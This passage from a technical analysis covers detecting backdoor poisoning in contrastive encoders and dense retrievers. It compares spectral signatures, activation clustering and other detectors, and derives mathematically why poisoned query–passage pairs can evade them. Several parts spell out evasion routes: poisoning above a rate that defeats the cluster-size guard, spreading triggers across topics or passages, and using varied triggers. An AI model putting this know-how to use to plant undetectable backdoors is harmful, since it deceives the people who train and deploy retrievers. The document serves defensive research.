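On the X-rays, the combined score beats the spectral score at every rate, but ranking images by percentile within each class accounts for most of the difference. Every class has a top 10%, including the clean one, so some clean images from the other class rank as high as the poisoned ones. A spectral score that ranked every poisoned X-ray above every clean one in its class would have AUCs of only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three rates. The measured values are almost identical, so the spectral score was already nearly perfect within the target class. The combined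 score did not clearly improve on clustering either. At the 10% rate, clustering raised no false alarms, and its yes-or-no flag had an AUC of 0.998.

Both detectors failed on CIFAR-10 at the 10% rate, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. The target class had 5,000 clean images and gained 5,000 poisoned ones. If k-means had separated them, each cluster would have held half the class, and the guard would have prevented either from being flagged. By the same reasoning, an attacker can avoid the flag in a dataset with ten equal classes by poisoning more than about 5.4% of it. Tamang confirmed that clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any run, but did not inspect the clusters.

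Tamang does not explain why the spectral method fails, but the score's formula suggests a possible reason. The score measures distance from the overall mean. When half the class is poisoned, that mean lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups, so images in both get similar scores however well separated the groups are.

The guard also failed to prevent some false alarms. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged no images in three of five runs, but 1,731 in one and 1,499 in another. Tamang leaves the cause open. The limit for a class of 5,000 is 1,750 images, so a single clean class with an uneven split could explain each number. A 33% cluster was mostly poison in one experiment, while a cluster of almost 35% may have been entirely clean in another, so no size threshold can separate such cases.

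### One direction against a two-way split

Clustering in ten dimensions can still miss poison that a single direction misses, because k-means makes only one cut, the one that most reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centers. Separating a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ from a clean group at distance $\|\Delta\|$ reduces this total by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ per example. The same quantity determines whether the strongest spectral direction points to the poison. Cutting a normally distributed class in half reduces the total by about 0.64 times the class's variance in the direction of the cut, per example.

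In the earlier example of a class with two kinds of scene, the variance along the scene axis was 2, so separating the scenes gains about 1.3. With 5% poison at a distance of 6 units, isolating the poison gains 1.71, so k-means isolates it. With 1% poison, isolating it gains only 0.36, so k-means separates the scenes instead. In this example, k-means switches to the scenes when poison falls below roughly 4%, slightly sooner than the spectral score, which switches at 2.9%. A defender using spectral scores can recover the 1% group by adding a second direction, but k-means still makes only one cut when given more dimensions.

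At high poisoning rates, activation clustering has the advantage instead, because k-means can separate two groups of equal size that the spectral score cannot distinguish. The defender then needs the reclassification test to identify the poisoned group, since size no longer indicates which one it is.

Neither method finds poisoned examples that overlap with the clean ones in the leading directions. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, one attack on the narrower network added a nearly invisible chessboard pattern to images from nine classes, and the backdoor worked on 99% of triggered images. Spectral scores flagged 17% of the poisoned images and 18% of the clean ones, and clustering flagged 23% of the poisoned images and 42% of the clean ones, so both did worse than random flagging.

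## Applying the detectors to query–passage pairs that have no class

On a classifier's training set, the detectors compare examples that share a label. Retrieval data has no class labels. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) conclude that activation clustering does not apply to unlabelled data, since it looks for an uneven split within each class. Spectral signatures has the same limitation because it centres and scores one class at a time. To use either method on a retriever, a defender has to decide which vector represents a pair, which pairs to compare, and how many to remove.

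### Which vector stands for a pair

The defender can inspect the query's vector, the passage's vector, the two concatenated (1,536 numbers in DPR), or their difference. Xu, Hua and Xiao used query embeddings. The entries in the table below are untested predictions based on the contrastive loss.

| Poisoned pair | Query vector | Passage vector | Both joined | Query minus passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
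| Trigger in query, passage replaced by a chosen one | Triggered queries gather near the chosen passage | Identical copies of one vector | Both traces | Little, if the backdoor works |
| Trigger in query and passage, pairing kept | Shared shift | Shared shift | Both shifts | Shifts largely cancel |
| Trigger in passage only, pairing kept | Nothing | Shared shift, perhaps faint | Same shift, more topic variation | Same shift, less topic variation |

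Taking the difference between a query's vector and its passage's vector can hide a poisoned pair, although it should also remove much of the ordinary variation, because the two texts share a topic. Training treats a poisoned pair as a match like any other and pulls its two vectors together. Once the encoders have learned the backdoor, the difference is small, and a spectral score, which flags vectors far from the mean, would rank the pair among the least suspicious. In DPR the two vectors cancel only partially, because its dot product does not force them to coincide. The difference helps most against a trigger in the passage alone, but that may be a weak attack, since such a trigger does not help the encoders learn which query belongs to the passage.

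Joining the query and passage vectors covers both sides, but it can weaken the signal from a trigger that moves only one of them. Suppose a topic axis has a variance of 2 among queries and among passages, and each query sits at the same position on it as its passage. The joined vectors then have a variance of 4 along the shared axis. A trigger that moves only the query by 6 units also moves the joined vector by 6, so the ratio of its squared distance to the topic variance is halved. A trigger that moves both texts by 6 units doubles the squared distance, which offsets the doubled variance.

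A defender could also score queries and passages separately and give each pair the more extreme of its two percentile ranks. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi did something similar when they scored each program by its most extreme context vector. This produces more false alarms. If each side flags 1% of clean pairs, both together flag up to 2%.

The vectors should come from the trained encoder's output. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested 10,000 programs, 5% of them poisoned, and found that the encoder output formed two clear groups, while word counts and the same network's learned token embeddings did not separate the poisoned programs from the clean ones.

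The detectors are at a further disadvantage on BERT-based retrievers, because these start from a pre-trained model. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared image classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers fine-tuned from a pre-trained network. Against one clean-label attack, spectral signatures found 88% of the poisoned images after training from scratch and 39% after fine-tuning. The poisoning rates differed (1% and 5%), so the comparison is loose, but plots at an equal 20% rate also show more overlap between clean and poisoned images after fine-tuning. Pan, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the network's existing knowledge makes the two groups harder to separate.

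A defender can search for poison with one encoder and deploy another. Tejankar and colleagues searched for poison with an image model that was easy to backdoor, then trained a different model on the cleaned data. The attack on one of their other models was too weak for their detector to find the poison. Nobody appears to have tried a separate detection encoder with a retriever, which would mean training one encoder only to filter the pairs.

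### Comparing all pairs at once

The simplest group to run the detectors on is the whole training set. Pan and colleagues tried this with SimCLR, a contrastive method for images, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For activation clustering they processed all images together, and for spectral signatures they took the vectors from the contrastive encoder. The first two attacks in the table poisoned 2,500 images, half of one class, and the third poisoned 500.

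| Trigger | Spectral recall | Spectral false positive rate | Clustering recall | Clustering false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 0.08% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 28.6% |
| Coloured square | 0.44% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 28.4% |
| Frequency pattern | 1.2% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 21.3% |

The spectral figures correspond to removing 3,750 images for each of the first two attacks, including 2 poisoned images for the first and 11 for the second. Removing 3,750 at random would have caught about 188. The first two attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, so they may have left little to find. The frequency pattern worked on 81% of triggered images, but spectral signatures caught only 6 of 500 poisoned images, slightly fewer than chance. Clustering did better than chance on that attack, but after it removed the images it flagged, the attack still succeeded 36.5% of the time, and accuracy on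 ordinary images fell from 85% to 79%.

These results don't show how much of the failure comes from pooling the classes and how much from contrastive training. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) suggests that labels alone would not have made activation clustering work. It reports silhouette scores for each class on CIFAR-10, and the attacked class scored lower than unpoisoned ones, so a defender looking for the clearest split would have picked the wrong class.

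Pooling weakens the signal by itself, whatever the training method. Take the earlier class of 1,000 examples, in which 50 poisoned ones lay 6 units from the clean mean and added 1.71 to the variance along their axis. In a training set of 50,000, the same 50 examples add

$$0.001 \times 0.999 \times 36 \approx 0.036$$

If the clean variance is 2 along one topic axis and 1 in every other direction, the poisoned axis has a variance of only 1.036, so the top singular vector lies along the topic axis. The 1.5 rule then removes 75 examples, of which 0.075 are poisoned on average, even though the poison is in the same position as before. The separability condition of Tran and colleagues would require the poisoned mean to lie about 110 units from the clean mean.

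Even without any topics, 0.036 would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. If the clean vectors have 768 dimensions and a true variance of exactly 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that the largest variance measured in a sample of 50,000 will be about $(1+\sqrt{768/50{,}000})^2 \approx 1.26$ by chance.

### How uneven the variance of retrieval embeddings is

Real embeddings have far more than one topic axis. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2026), in *Spectral Tempering for Embedding Compression in Dense Passage Retrieval*, measured the variance along each principal direction for samples of a million embeddings from Natural Questions and from MS MARCO, a web-search dataset. Across a range of retrievers, they found that a few directions had very high variance, after which the variance declined over many directions to a nearly flat floor.

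Their compression method shows how fast the decline is. It takes the average variance of the last 10% of directions as a noise floor and computes how far the variance at each rank exceeds it:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(i) = \max\left(0, \frac{\lambda_i - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th largest variance. It then divides by the value at the "knee", the rank where the steep fall ends, and caps the result at 1. For GTE-7B, a retriever with 3,584 numbers per vector, on Natural Questions, the values are:

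| Rank of direction | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess variance relative to the knee | 1.00 (capped) | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

From rank 128 onwards, the excess roughly halves each time the rank doubles. The cap hides the values for the leading directions, which a spectral score uses, but indirect evidence suggests that they are also very uneven. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas kept only the top 64 directions of another retriever, Jina-v4, and measured search quality on MS MARCO by how high the first correct answer ranked. The score was 18.6 out of 100 with the variances unchanged and 24.2 after rescaling them to be equal, which suggests that the first few directions had been outweighing the others.

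We can roughly estimate what a defender gains by scoring along several directions. Suppose the poison lies along an axis that overlaps with no topic and whose variance would otherwise be at the noise floor. The poison then adds variance nearly in proportion to the poisoning rate. If the excess variance of topics falls as one over the rank, halving the poisoning rate moves the poison from, say, the 128th direction to about the 256th. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi settled on 10 directions. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried up to 50, which is still far short of the 256th.

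Both the calculation and its application to poison are untested. The variances come from passages, and query vectors may have a different distribution. GTE-7B is also much larger than a BERT-based encoder, although the paper's plots show the same general decline for every retriever examined.

### Topic clusters and shared passages

Splitting the pairs into smaller groups raises the poisoning rate only if it concentrates the poisoned pairs. In the example with one topic axis, 50 poisoned pairs can determine the top direction in a group of up to about 1,750 pairs, which is roughly the group size when 50,000 pairs are divided into 29 equal topic clusters. If all 50 poisoned pairs land in one cluster, the spectral score may detect them. If the attacker put the trigger into queries on every topic and the clusters follow those topics, each cluster gets one or two poisoned pairs and the rate stays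 at about 0.1%.

The vector used for clustering therefore matters as much as the vector used for scoring. In the umbrella attack, all the poisoned pairs have the same passage, so clustering by passage vectors groups them with genuine questions about umbrellas. The passage thus takes the role that the label has in a classifier. The defender can then score the query vectors within that group, where poisoned questions about tulips and tax returns stand out. Clean-label pairs keep their own passages, so clustering by passage would scatter them unless the trigger itself has pulled their passage vectors together. This is also analysis rather than a reported experimental result.

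Clustering can also group poisoned examples so well that a detector misses them. Tejankar and colleagues divided about 127,000 images into 1,000 clusters, an average of 127 each, and in one setting 650 of the images were poisoned. Contrastive training tends to place such images near one another, so a few clusters could be almost entirely poison. A detector that looks for a minority inside each cluster would then find nothing in those clusters, or would flag the few clean images in them.

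Their method, PatchSearch, avoids this problem by using the clusters for a different test. In each round, it takes two images from each remaining cluster, cuts out the patch that most influences each image's cluster assignment, and pastes it onto other images. A trigger would move those images to the cluster the patch came from, so PatchSearch counts how many move there. It then drops the 25% of clusters with the lowest scores, so it examines only about 6% of the images overall. Ranking images by this score alone gave very low precision at high recall in some cases. Tejankar and colleagues therefore used the 20 most suspicious patches to train a classifier, which found about 98% of the poisoned images at about 55% precision. A text version could copy suspicious words into other queries and count how many change cluster. This would work better for a single odd word than for a trigger such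 as grammatical mistakes.

Grouping pairs that share exactly the same passage requires no network. Most passages in a retrieval training set have only a few queries, too few for a meaningful direction of variation. The umbrella passage, with several hundred queries, would stand out from the count alone. Scoring the queries inside that group could do harm, because if 300 are poisoned and 3 are genuine, the mean lies among the poisoned queries and the genuine ones get the highest scores.

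A high count isn't proof of an attack either. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched for poison in CC3M, a web collection of captioned images used to train CLIP, which matches images with captions. They found 798 similar images of a birthday cake with the same caption, about 0.03% of the data, and no sign that anyone had planted them. The model had still learned a kind of natural backdoor from these images. When Huang and colleagues recovered a pattern from the model and added it to test images, the model matched 92% of them to the meaning of the birthday-cake caption. Deleting such a group may be sensible even without an attacker. An attacker who spreads the poison over many different passages avoids a high count.

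### How many pairs to remove

Spectral signatures removes 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned, but the defender doesn't know how many were poisoned. Le and colleagues considered this unrealistic and instead removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the training data, whatever the poisoning rate. They still drew on knowledge of the attack, since 15% is 1.5 times the highest rate they tested. At their lowest rate, 1%, removing 10% of the data means at least nine in ten removed examples are clean.

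Le and colleagues tested the detector on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two language models for code, trained to summarize functions. They tried 28 detector settings against nine attacks, and in two-thirds of the scenarios the usual settings were not the best. In the most striking case, where the trigger was randomly generated dead code and the poisoning rate was 5%, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after a defence with the usual settings and 4.3% of the time with the best ones. But the researchers found the best settings by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, which a defender can't do. The best settings also differed between low and high poisoning rates.

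They also found that recall was a poor guide to whether the retrained model was safe. One reason may be that the attack depends on how many poisoned examples remain. Pan and colleagues found that more than 30 remaining poisoned images, out of 50,000, could still give classifiers an attack success rate above 30%. If the threshold is similar for a retriever, which is untested, a recall of 90% would be safe with 100 poisoned pairs, where 10 would remain, but not with 1,000, where 100 would remain.

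Large training sets make precision a problem. According to Huang and colleagues, an attack on CLIP can succeed with only 0.01% of the training data poisoned, or 300 items in 3 million. Suppose a detector finds all 300 and has a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags 29,997 of the 2,999,700 clean items, so its precision is

$$\frac{300}{300 + 29{,}997} \approx 1\%$$

To reach 50% precision, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.01%. A detector can have an AUC very close to 1 and still have a false positive rate far above that.

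Whether this matters depends on what the defender wants. Deleting 30,000 pairs removes 1% of the training data, which a retriever can probably spare. Reading them all to find out whether there was an attack would take about 83 hours at ten seconds a pair. Huang and colleagues deleted the top 10% of CC3M by a neighbourhood score, which needs no classes. After retraining, most attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time and accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy held up partly because the outliers in CC3M include a lot of junk, such as placeholders for missing pictures. A carefully made set of questions and passages contains less junk, and its outliers may be rare but valid topics.

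Huang and colleagues also mention setting the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A spectral score is a square, so this threshold can flag more clean examples than it would if the scores were normally distributed. If the clean positions along $v$ are normally distributed, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean score flags about 2.2% of clean examples, or 66,000 in 3 million. Heavier tails change this share, and the defender can't tell by how much from the suspect data alone.

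### Calibrating on trusted data

A defender who has pairs known to be clean can measure the false positive rate instead of assuming it. The defender can train a second encoder on most of these pairs with the same recipe, score the rest with the same detector, and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. Because the suspect encoder's vectors may have a different scale, the defender would first divide each encoder's scores by their median. If clean scores have the same shape in both encoders, about 1% of the clean suspect pairs will exceed the threshold. No experiment yet shows how well this holds for retrievers.

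The number of trusted pairs limits how strict the threshold can be. With 10,000 held-out pairs, the 1% threshold is set by the 100 highest scores, and the true false positive rate could be roughly 0.9% to 1.1%. In a training set of 3 million, that means between 27,000 and 33,000 false alarms, so the defender can't tell from the number of flagged pairs whether 300 poisoned ones are among them. Setting a 0.01% threshold with the same relative accuracy would take about a million trusted pairs, and a defender who had that many might prefer to train on them and discard the rest.

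The second encoder could also help separate poisoned pairs from pairs on unusual topics, since unusual topics should score high in both encoders and poisoned pairs only in the one that learned the backdoor. A defender could run the suspect pairs through both and flag those whose percentile rank is much higher in the suspect encoder. Ranks are necessary because the two encoders' vectors don't share a coordinate system. This idea is also untested, and it assumes that the trusted data covers the same topics. Tejankar and colleagues warn that trusted data carries the biases of its sources. An encoder trained on encyclopedia questions might give household questions unusual scores, or fail to recognise the ordinary ones.

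Evidence from images suggests that a small trusted set can reveal poison that spectral scores miss. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 clean, unlabelled images in their method, ASSET, which repeatedly adjusts a detector network to give the clean images a low loss and suspicious training images a high one. The two adjustments roughly cancel for clean training images, so mainly the poisoned ones end up with a high loss. On the three SimCLR attacks above, ASSET found 91% to 97% of the poison with a false positive rate below 1%.

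ASSET sets its threshold without knowing the poisoning rate. It discards the half of the training images with the highest losses, fits a normal distribution to the remaining losses, and flags any image whose loss is extremely unlikely under that distribution. This requires that less than half the data is poisoned and that the earlier step has compressed the clean losses into a narrow range near zero. Ordinary spectral scores have no such step, so the same rule applied to them would flag much of the clean data's upper tail.

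Trusted data doesn't always help at larger scale. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* also tested SCAn, a detector that uses clean examples to model how representations normally vary. Given a random 10% of the test images, SCAn identified the poisoned class on CIFAR-10, but it failed completely on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, far fewer than the number of topics in a retriever's training set.

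## Where contrastive training puts poisoned examples

Spectral signatures and activation clustering can only find poisoned examples whose representations training has moved away from those of clean examples. In a classifier, training tends to do this because the trigger predicts the attacker's label, as Tran and colleagues argued. A contrastive encoder has no labels to predict, and *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes attacks on it as manipulating the geometry of representations rather than decision boundaries. The position of a triggered text therefore depends on which vectors the loss moves it towards or away from.

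### The pull and the push on a poisoned pair

For a query with vector $q$, let $p^+$ be the vector of its own passage and $p^-_j$ the vector of negative $j$. Let $P_j$ be the probability that the InfoNCE loss assigns to that negative, which is its share of the total in the denominator:

$$P_j = \frac{\exp(s(q,p^-_j)/\tau)}{\exp(s(q,p^+)/\tau) + \sum_{k}\exp(s(q,p^-_k)/\tau)}$$

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived how the loss changes with each score:

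$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s(q,p^+)} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j P_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s(q,p^-_j)} = \frac{1}{\tau}P_j$$

Training reduces the loss, so it raises the first score and lowers the others. The pull towards the matching passage is exactly as strong as all the pushes from the negatives together. When the score is a dot product, as in DPR, the chain rule gives the direction in which the query vector moves:

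$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j P_j\,(p^+ - p^-_j)$$

Each negative moves the query along the difference between the query's positive passage and that negative, so anything the two passages have in common cancels out.

This cancellation matters for a clean-label attack that puts the trigger into both the query and the passage. As a simplification, suppose that a triggered passage has the vector $c + t$, where $c$ depends on its topic and $t$ is the same for every triggered passage, while a clean passage has only $c$. The difference between a triggered passage and a clean negative is then $(c^+ - c_j) + t$. The difference between two triggered passages is just $c^+ - c_j$. Adding up all the negatives gives

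$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\sum_j P_j\,(c^+ - c_j) + P_{\text{clean}}\,t\right]$$

where $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the total probability on the clean negatives. The sum moves the query towards its own topic, as it would for any query. The last term moves every triggered query in the same direction, $t$, so it is the force that could produce a separate group for a detector to find. Only clean negatives supply it.

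### Triggered negatives and clean negatives

If an attacker poisons 20% of the pairs and the retriever trains on batches of 128, about 25 of a triggered query's 127 in-batch negatives will also contain the trigger. In the table, $\tau$ is 1, and topic alone gives a triggered query a score of 7 with its own passage and 3 with every other passage. During training, the trigger adds more and more to the query's score with any triggered passage.

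| Score added by the trigger | Pull towards $t$, 25 triggered negatives | Push from those 25 negatives | Pull towards $t$, all negatives clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

With 25 triggered negatives, the pull towards the trigger soon fades, while the push between triggered pairs grows. When the trigger adds 4 points, each triggered negative pushes the query about 55 times as hard as a clean one. Since the trigger's contribution cancels between triggered pairs, this push separates triggered queries by topic. The loss is still 0.40, and the encoders can only reduce it much further by separating the triggered pairs. If all the negatives are clean, the loss is only 0.04 at this point and nothing pushes the triggered queries apart.

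If an encoder's embeddings of triggered texts did not depend on topic, a triggered query's own passage and the 25 other triggered passages in the batch would all get the same score. With in-batch negatives, the loss on that query could not fall below $\ln 26 \approx 3.3$. A classifier has no such limit, because its poisoned examples all share one label and the trigger alone predicts it.

Clean hard negatives have the opposite effect. They share words with the query, so their topic vectors are probably close to the correct passage's. When $c^+ - c_j$ is small, the two passages differ mostly by $t$, and the trigger becomes the easiest way to tell them apart. Triggered queries can then cluster around it, which fits what Long and colleagues found when they varied the negatives in DPR.

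In the umbrella attack, every poisoned query has the same passage. If two poisoned pairs fall into one batch, the difference between their passages is zero, so neither query pushes the other away. Clean negatives pull both queries towards the umbrella passage, and the loss doesn't reward the encoder for preserving what made them different, such as one being about tulips. These dirty-label queries should therefore cluster more tightly than clean-label ones. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found poisoned examples in CLIP tightly clustered and far from clean data.

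The temperature also affects how strongly triggered examples in a batch repel each other. If a triggered negative's cosine similarity with the query is 0.2 higher than a clean negative's, it is pushed away 1.5 times as strongly at a temperature of 0.5, 7 times at 0.1 and 17 times at 0.07. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that CLIP's learned temperature usually settles near 0.01, where the ratio would be nearly 500 million. In Wang and Liu's plots of clean CIFAR-10 images, a temperature of 0.07 spread the representations almost evenly, while 0.2 left them in local clusters. A low temperature might also spread out a triggered group, but they did not test poisoned data.

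### Matched attacks on image encoders

The most direct evidence on whether poisoned and clean examples mix comes from images. In a USENIX Security paper from August 2024, Li and colleagues built TRL (for "trojan learning"), a framework that runs closely matched attacks on supervised and contrastive training. In the main comparison, both kinds of attack added a trigger to images from a single target class, so both were clean-label. One trigger was a 5 × 5 pixel patch, and the other strengthened certain frequencies across the whole image.

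They poisoned 1% of the training data and trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Supervised training ran for 20 passes through the data and contrastive training for 500, so that the networks would reach similar accuracy. The contrastive methods were SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, which all train the network to give similar vectors to two randomly altered ("augmented") versions of the same image. SimCLR and MoCo also push the vectors of different images apart, while BYOL instead trains one network to predict another's output. The frequency trigger worked on 98% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR, 89% with MoCo and 62% with BYOL. On ImageNet-100 it worked on only 42% to 48%.

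To measure how far the two groups mix, Li and colleagues defined an entanglement ratio. They sampled the same number of images from every class, plus that number of poisoned images, which they treated as an extra class. They then took a separate set $D^t$ of clean images from the target class and found each one's $k$ nearest neighbours in the sample. The ratio for a class $c$ is the average share of those neighbours that belong to it:

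$$\mathrm{ER}(c) = \frac{1}{|D^t|}\sum_{x \in D^t}\frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } x \text{ in class } c}{k}$$

Li and colleagues found that after supervised training, the poisoned images had a ratio close to that of any unrelated class, as expected if they lay in a region of their own. After contrastive training, their ratio was much higher than that of the unrelated classes. With MoCo on CIFAR-100 it was about 31%, roughly the same as for the target class itself, while random neighbours would give about 1% with 101 equal groups. A clean image of the target class was thus about as likely to have a poisoned image near it as another clean image of its own class.

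The exact value of this figure is uncertain. The sample sizes in the paper are 800 images per class and 1,000 test images, but a CIFAR-100 class has only 600 images in total, so this result probably rests on smaller samples. The 1% poisoning rate also amounts to 500 of the 50,000 training images, as many as CIFAR-100 provides for training on each class. If all the poison came from the target class, the encoder may have seen no clean images of that class, and the class's clean test images would then resemble the poisoned ones. This can't explain the difference between the two kinds of training, because the supervised networks had the same poisoning rate and didn't show the overlap.

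Choosing a different layer would probably not help a defender. When Li and colleagues cut a SimCLR encoder off at earlier layers, the entanglement ratios followed a similar pattern. The attack also grew stronger as ordinary accuracy rose. A classifier trained on an early layer had 65% accuracy and a 15% attack success rate, while one trained on the last layer had 83% and 86%. Three other network designs gave similar results.

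### What the detectors found

Li and colleagues gave activation clustering the class labels, which someone defending an unlabelled dataset would not have. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and the frequency trigger, the method still did not identify the target class, whose silhouette score was lower than that of some clean classes. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* later reported the same failure with a different attack.

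SCAn did better. It splits each representation into a part typical of the class and a part that varies between images, then looks for classes that fit a mixture of two groups better than a single group. Li and colleagues built its model of normal variation from 1,000 clean test images and tested it on 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean inputs. The table shows recall at three false positive rates.

| Trigger and training | Recall at 0.5% | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% |
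|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, supervised | 63.0% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| Frequency, contrastive | 28.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Patch, supervised | 51.5% | 71.8% | 85.5% |
| Patch, contrastive | 28.4% | 63.3% | 76.7% |

For the frequency trigger, contrastive training cut recall by more than half. Allowing more false alarms didn't help, so most of the poisoned inputs must have scored like clean ones. For the patch trigger, contrastive training lowered recall by 23 percentage points at the strictest setting and by about 9 at the other two.

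Even the worst result, a recall of 28% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, is 56 times the recall expected from random flagging. In a training set of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, it would mean flagging 140 poisoned images and about 250 clean ones. That is a precision of 36%, compared with 56% for the supervised figures. A defender could learn from such a list that an attack had taken place, but the 360 poisoned images left behind might well be enough to preserve the backdoor.

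A third detector uses the training loss instead of the representations. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on networks learning a trigger faster than ordinary content, so the loss on poisoned examples drops early. When it isolated 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, it caught 92.8% of the images with the frequency trigger under supervised training and 2.4% under contrastive training. For the patch trigger, the figures were 93.6% and 0.8%. In the contrastive runs, the loss on poisoned images fell about as fast as the loss on clean ones.

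### Learning the trigger and the meaning together

Li and colleagues explain these results by how each kind of training uses poisoned images. A classifier can learn the trigger from the poisoned images and the appearance of the class from the clean ones, because the label links the two. It doesn't have to place the two groups near each other, since both only need to fall on the same side of the decision boundary. Without labels, the poisoned images have to provide the link. They must keep enough of the target class's appearance to lie near its clean images and enough of the trigger to lie near one another, and the attack works only if the encoder learns both.

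This implies that an overly strong trigger should ruin a contrastive attack, and experiments support this. Li and colleagues increased the strength of the frequency trigger and measured the mutual information between the representations of clean images and their triggered copies, which estimates how much ordinary content remains after the trigger is added. In supervised training, the mutual information soon dropped to its minimum, but the attack still succeeded almost every time. In contrastive training, the success rate rose to nearly 100% and then collapsed as the mutual information fell further. The entanglement ratio rose and fell in much the same way.

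Patch size had a similar effect. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide:

| Width of patch in pixels | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 9.8% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| BYOL | 10.7% | 34.6% | 65.6% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| MoCo | 9.7% | 45.6% | 64.3% | 18.1% | 0.8% |

With ten classes, a trigger that does nothing should succeed about 10% of the time. Rates near zero are well below that. One reading is that the large patch moved the triggered images into a group of their own, which the classifier then assigned to some other class. Such a group should be easier to detect, although the attack would have failed anyway. The exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern, since another experiment in the same paper gives 33% for SimCLR with a 5 × 5 patch.

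BYOL has no negatives, so the InfoNCE loss's push away from negatives can't explain why poisoned and clean images mix there. In SimCLR, the push between triggered images was also weak. With 512 images in a batch, a triggered image had about 10 triggered versions of other images among its 1,022 negatives. At the temperature used, 0.5, the triggered negatives would supply only about 7% of the total push even if triggered images had a cosine similarity of 1 with each other and 0 with everything else. The overlap more likely comes from the choice of poisoned images, which all belonged to the target class and kept part of its appearance.

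Another experiment supports the claim that the training objective matters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an already backdoored encoder with labels, using 50 clean images per class and 50 poisoned images. The loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, as in ordinary supervised training. However, the encoder had already learned the trigger, which would have made the poisoned images easier to fit.

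### From image pairs to query–passage pairs

In image training, a pair consists of two versions of one picture. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) notes that a trigger that survives the random alterations can become a stable cue, because it is present on both sides of every match. A retriever is trained on pairs of different, unaltered texts, so the trigger becomes a cue only if the attacker puts it into both texts or links it to a chosen passage. A trigger in both texts may be a stronger shortcut than one in images, because a question and its answer may share few words and the encoder has to learn the connection, whereas two versions of a picture resemble each other from the start.

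Pre-training weakens the pull towards the trigger. The pull is proportional to $P_{\text{clean}}$, which is small if the right passage already scores well above the others on topic. In the earlier example, the right passage scored 7 on topic alone and the pull started at 0.56. If it had scored 12, the pull would have started at 0.01. BERT already encodes a lot about topics, so it might learn little about the trigger from easy in-batch negatives and would learn it mostly from hard negatives.

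The explanation for images depends on a target class, which the clean-label attack on DPR doesn't have. Its poisoned queries covered many topics, so they had no single group of clean examples to blend into. If the encoder keeps both topic and trigger, as the derivation suggests for in-batch negatives, each triggered query should lie near clean queries on its own topic, with all triggered queries shifted by the same amount. A detector's ability to find them would then depend on the size of the shift.

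For images, the attack failed when the trigger was strong enough to stand out. For retrieval, a stronger trigger may instead help the attack, because a triggered query returns a planted passage on an unrelated topic only if the trigger adds more to the score than the right passage gains from being on topic. A stronger trigger also shifts the vectors more, and a spectral score could detect that shift.

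Suppose the right passage leads by 10 points on topic, and the trigger moves queries and passages by the same distance $w$ in the same direction. The trigger then adds $w^2$ to the score, so the attack needs $w^2$ to be at least 10. In a training set with a poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, the shift adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)w^2$ to the variance of the queries along the trigger's direction. With $w^2 = 10$, that is 1.6 at a rate of 20% and 0.1 at a rate of 1%. If the variance is 2 along one topic axis and 1 in every other direction, as in the earlier examples, the variance along the trigger's direction is 2.6 at the 20% rate, which exceeds the topic axis, but only 1.1 at the 1% rate, which doesn't. Li and colleagues found entanglement at a poisoning rate of 1%, but in a retriever, a detector could fail at that rate even without entanglement.

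The illustration assumes that every triggered text moves in the same direction. A single made-up word might come close to that. Long and colleagues used 27 kinds of grammatical error as triggers, and the encoder may represent missing articles differently from wrong verb forms. The added variance would then be split among several directions, each harder to see. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) notes that attackers can also design poisoned examples to lie closer to clean ones.

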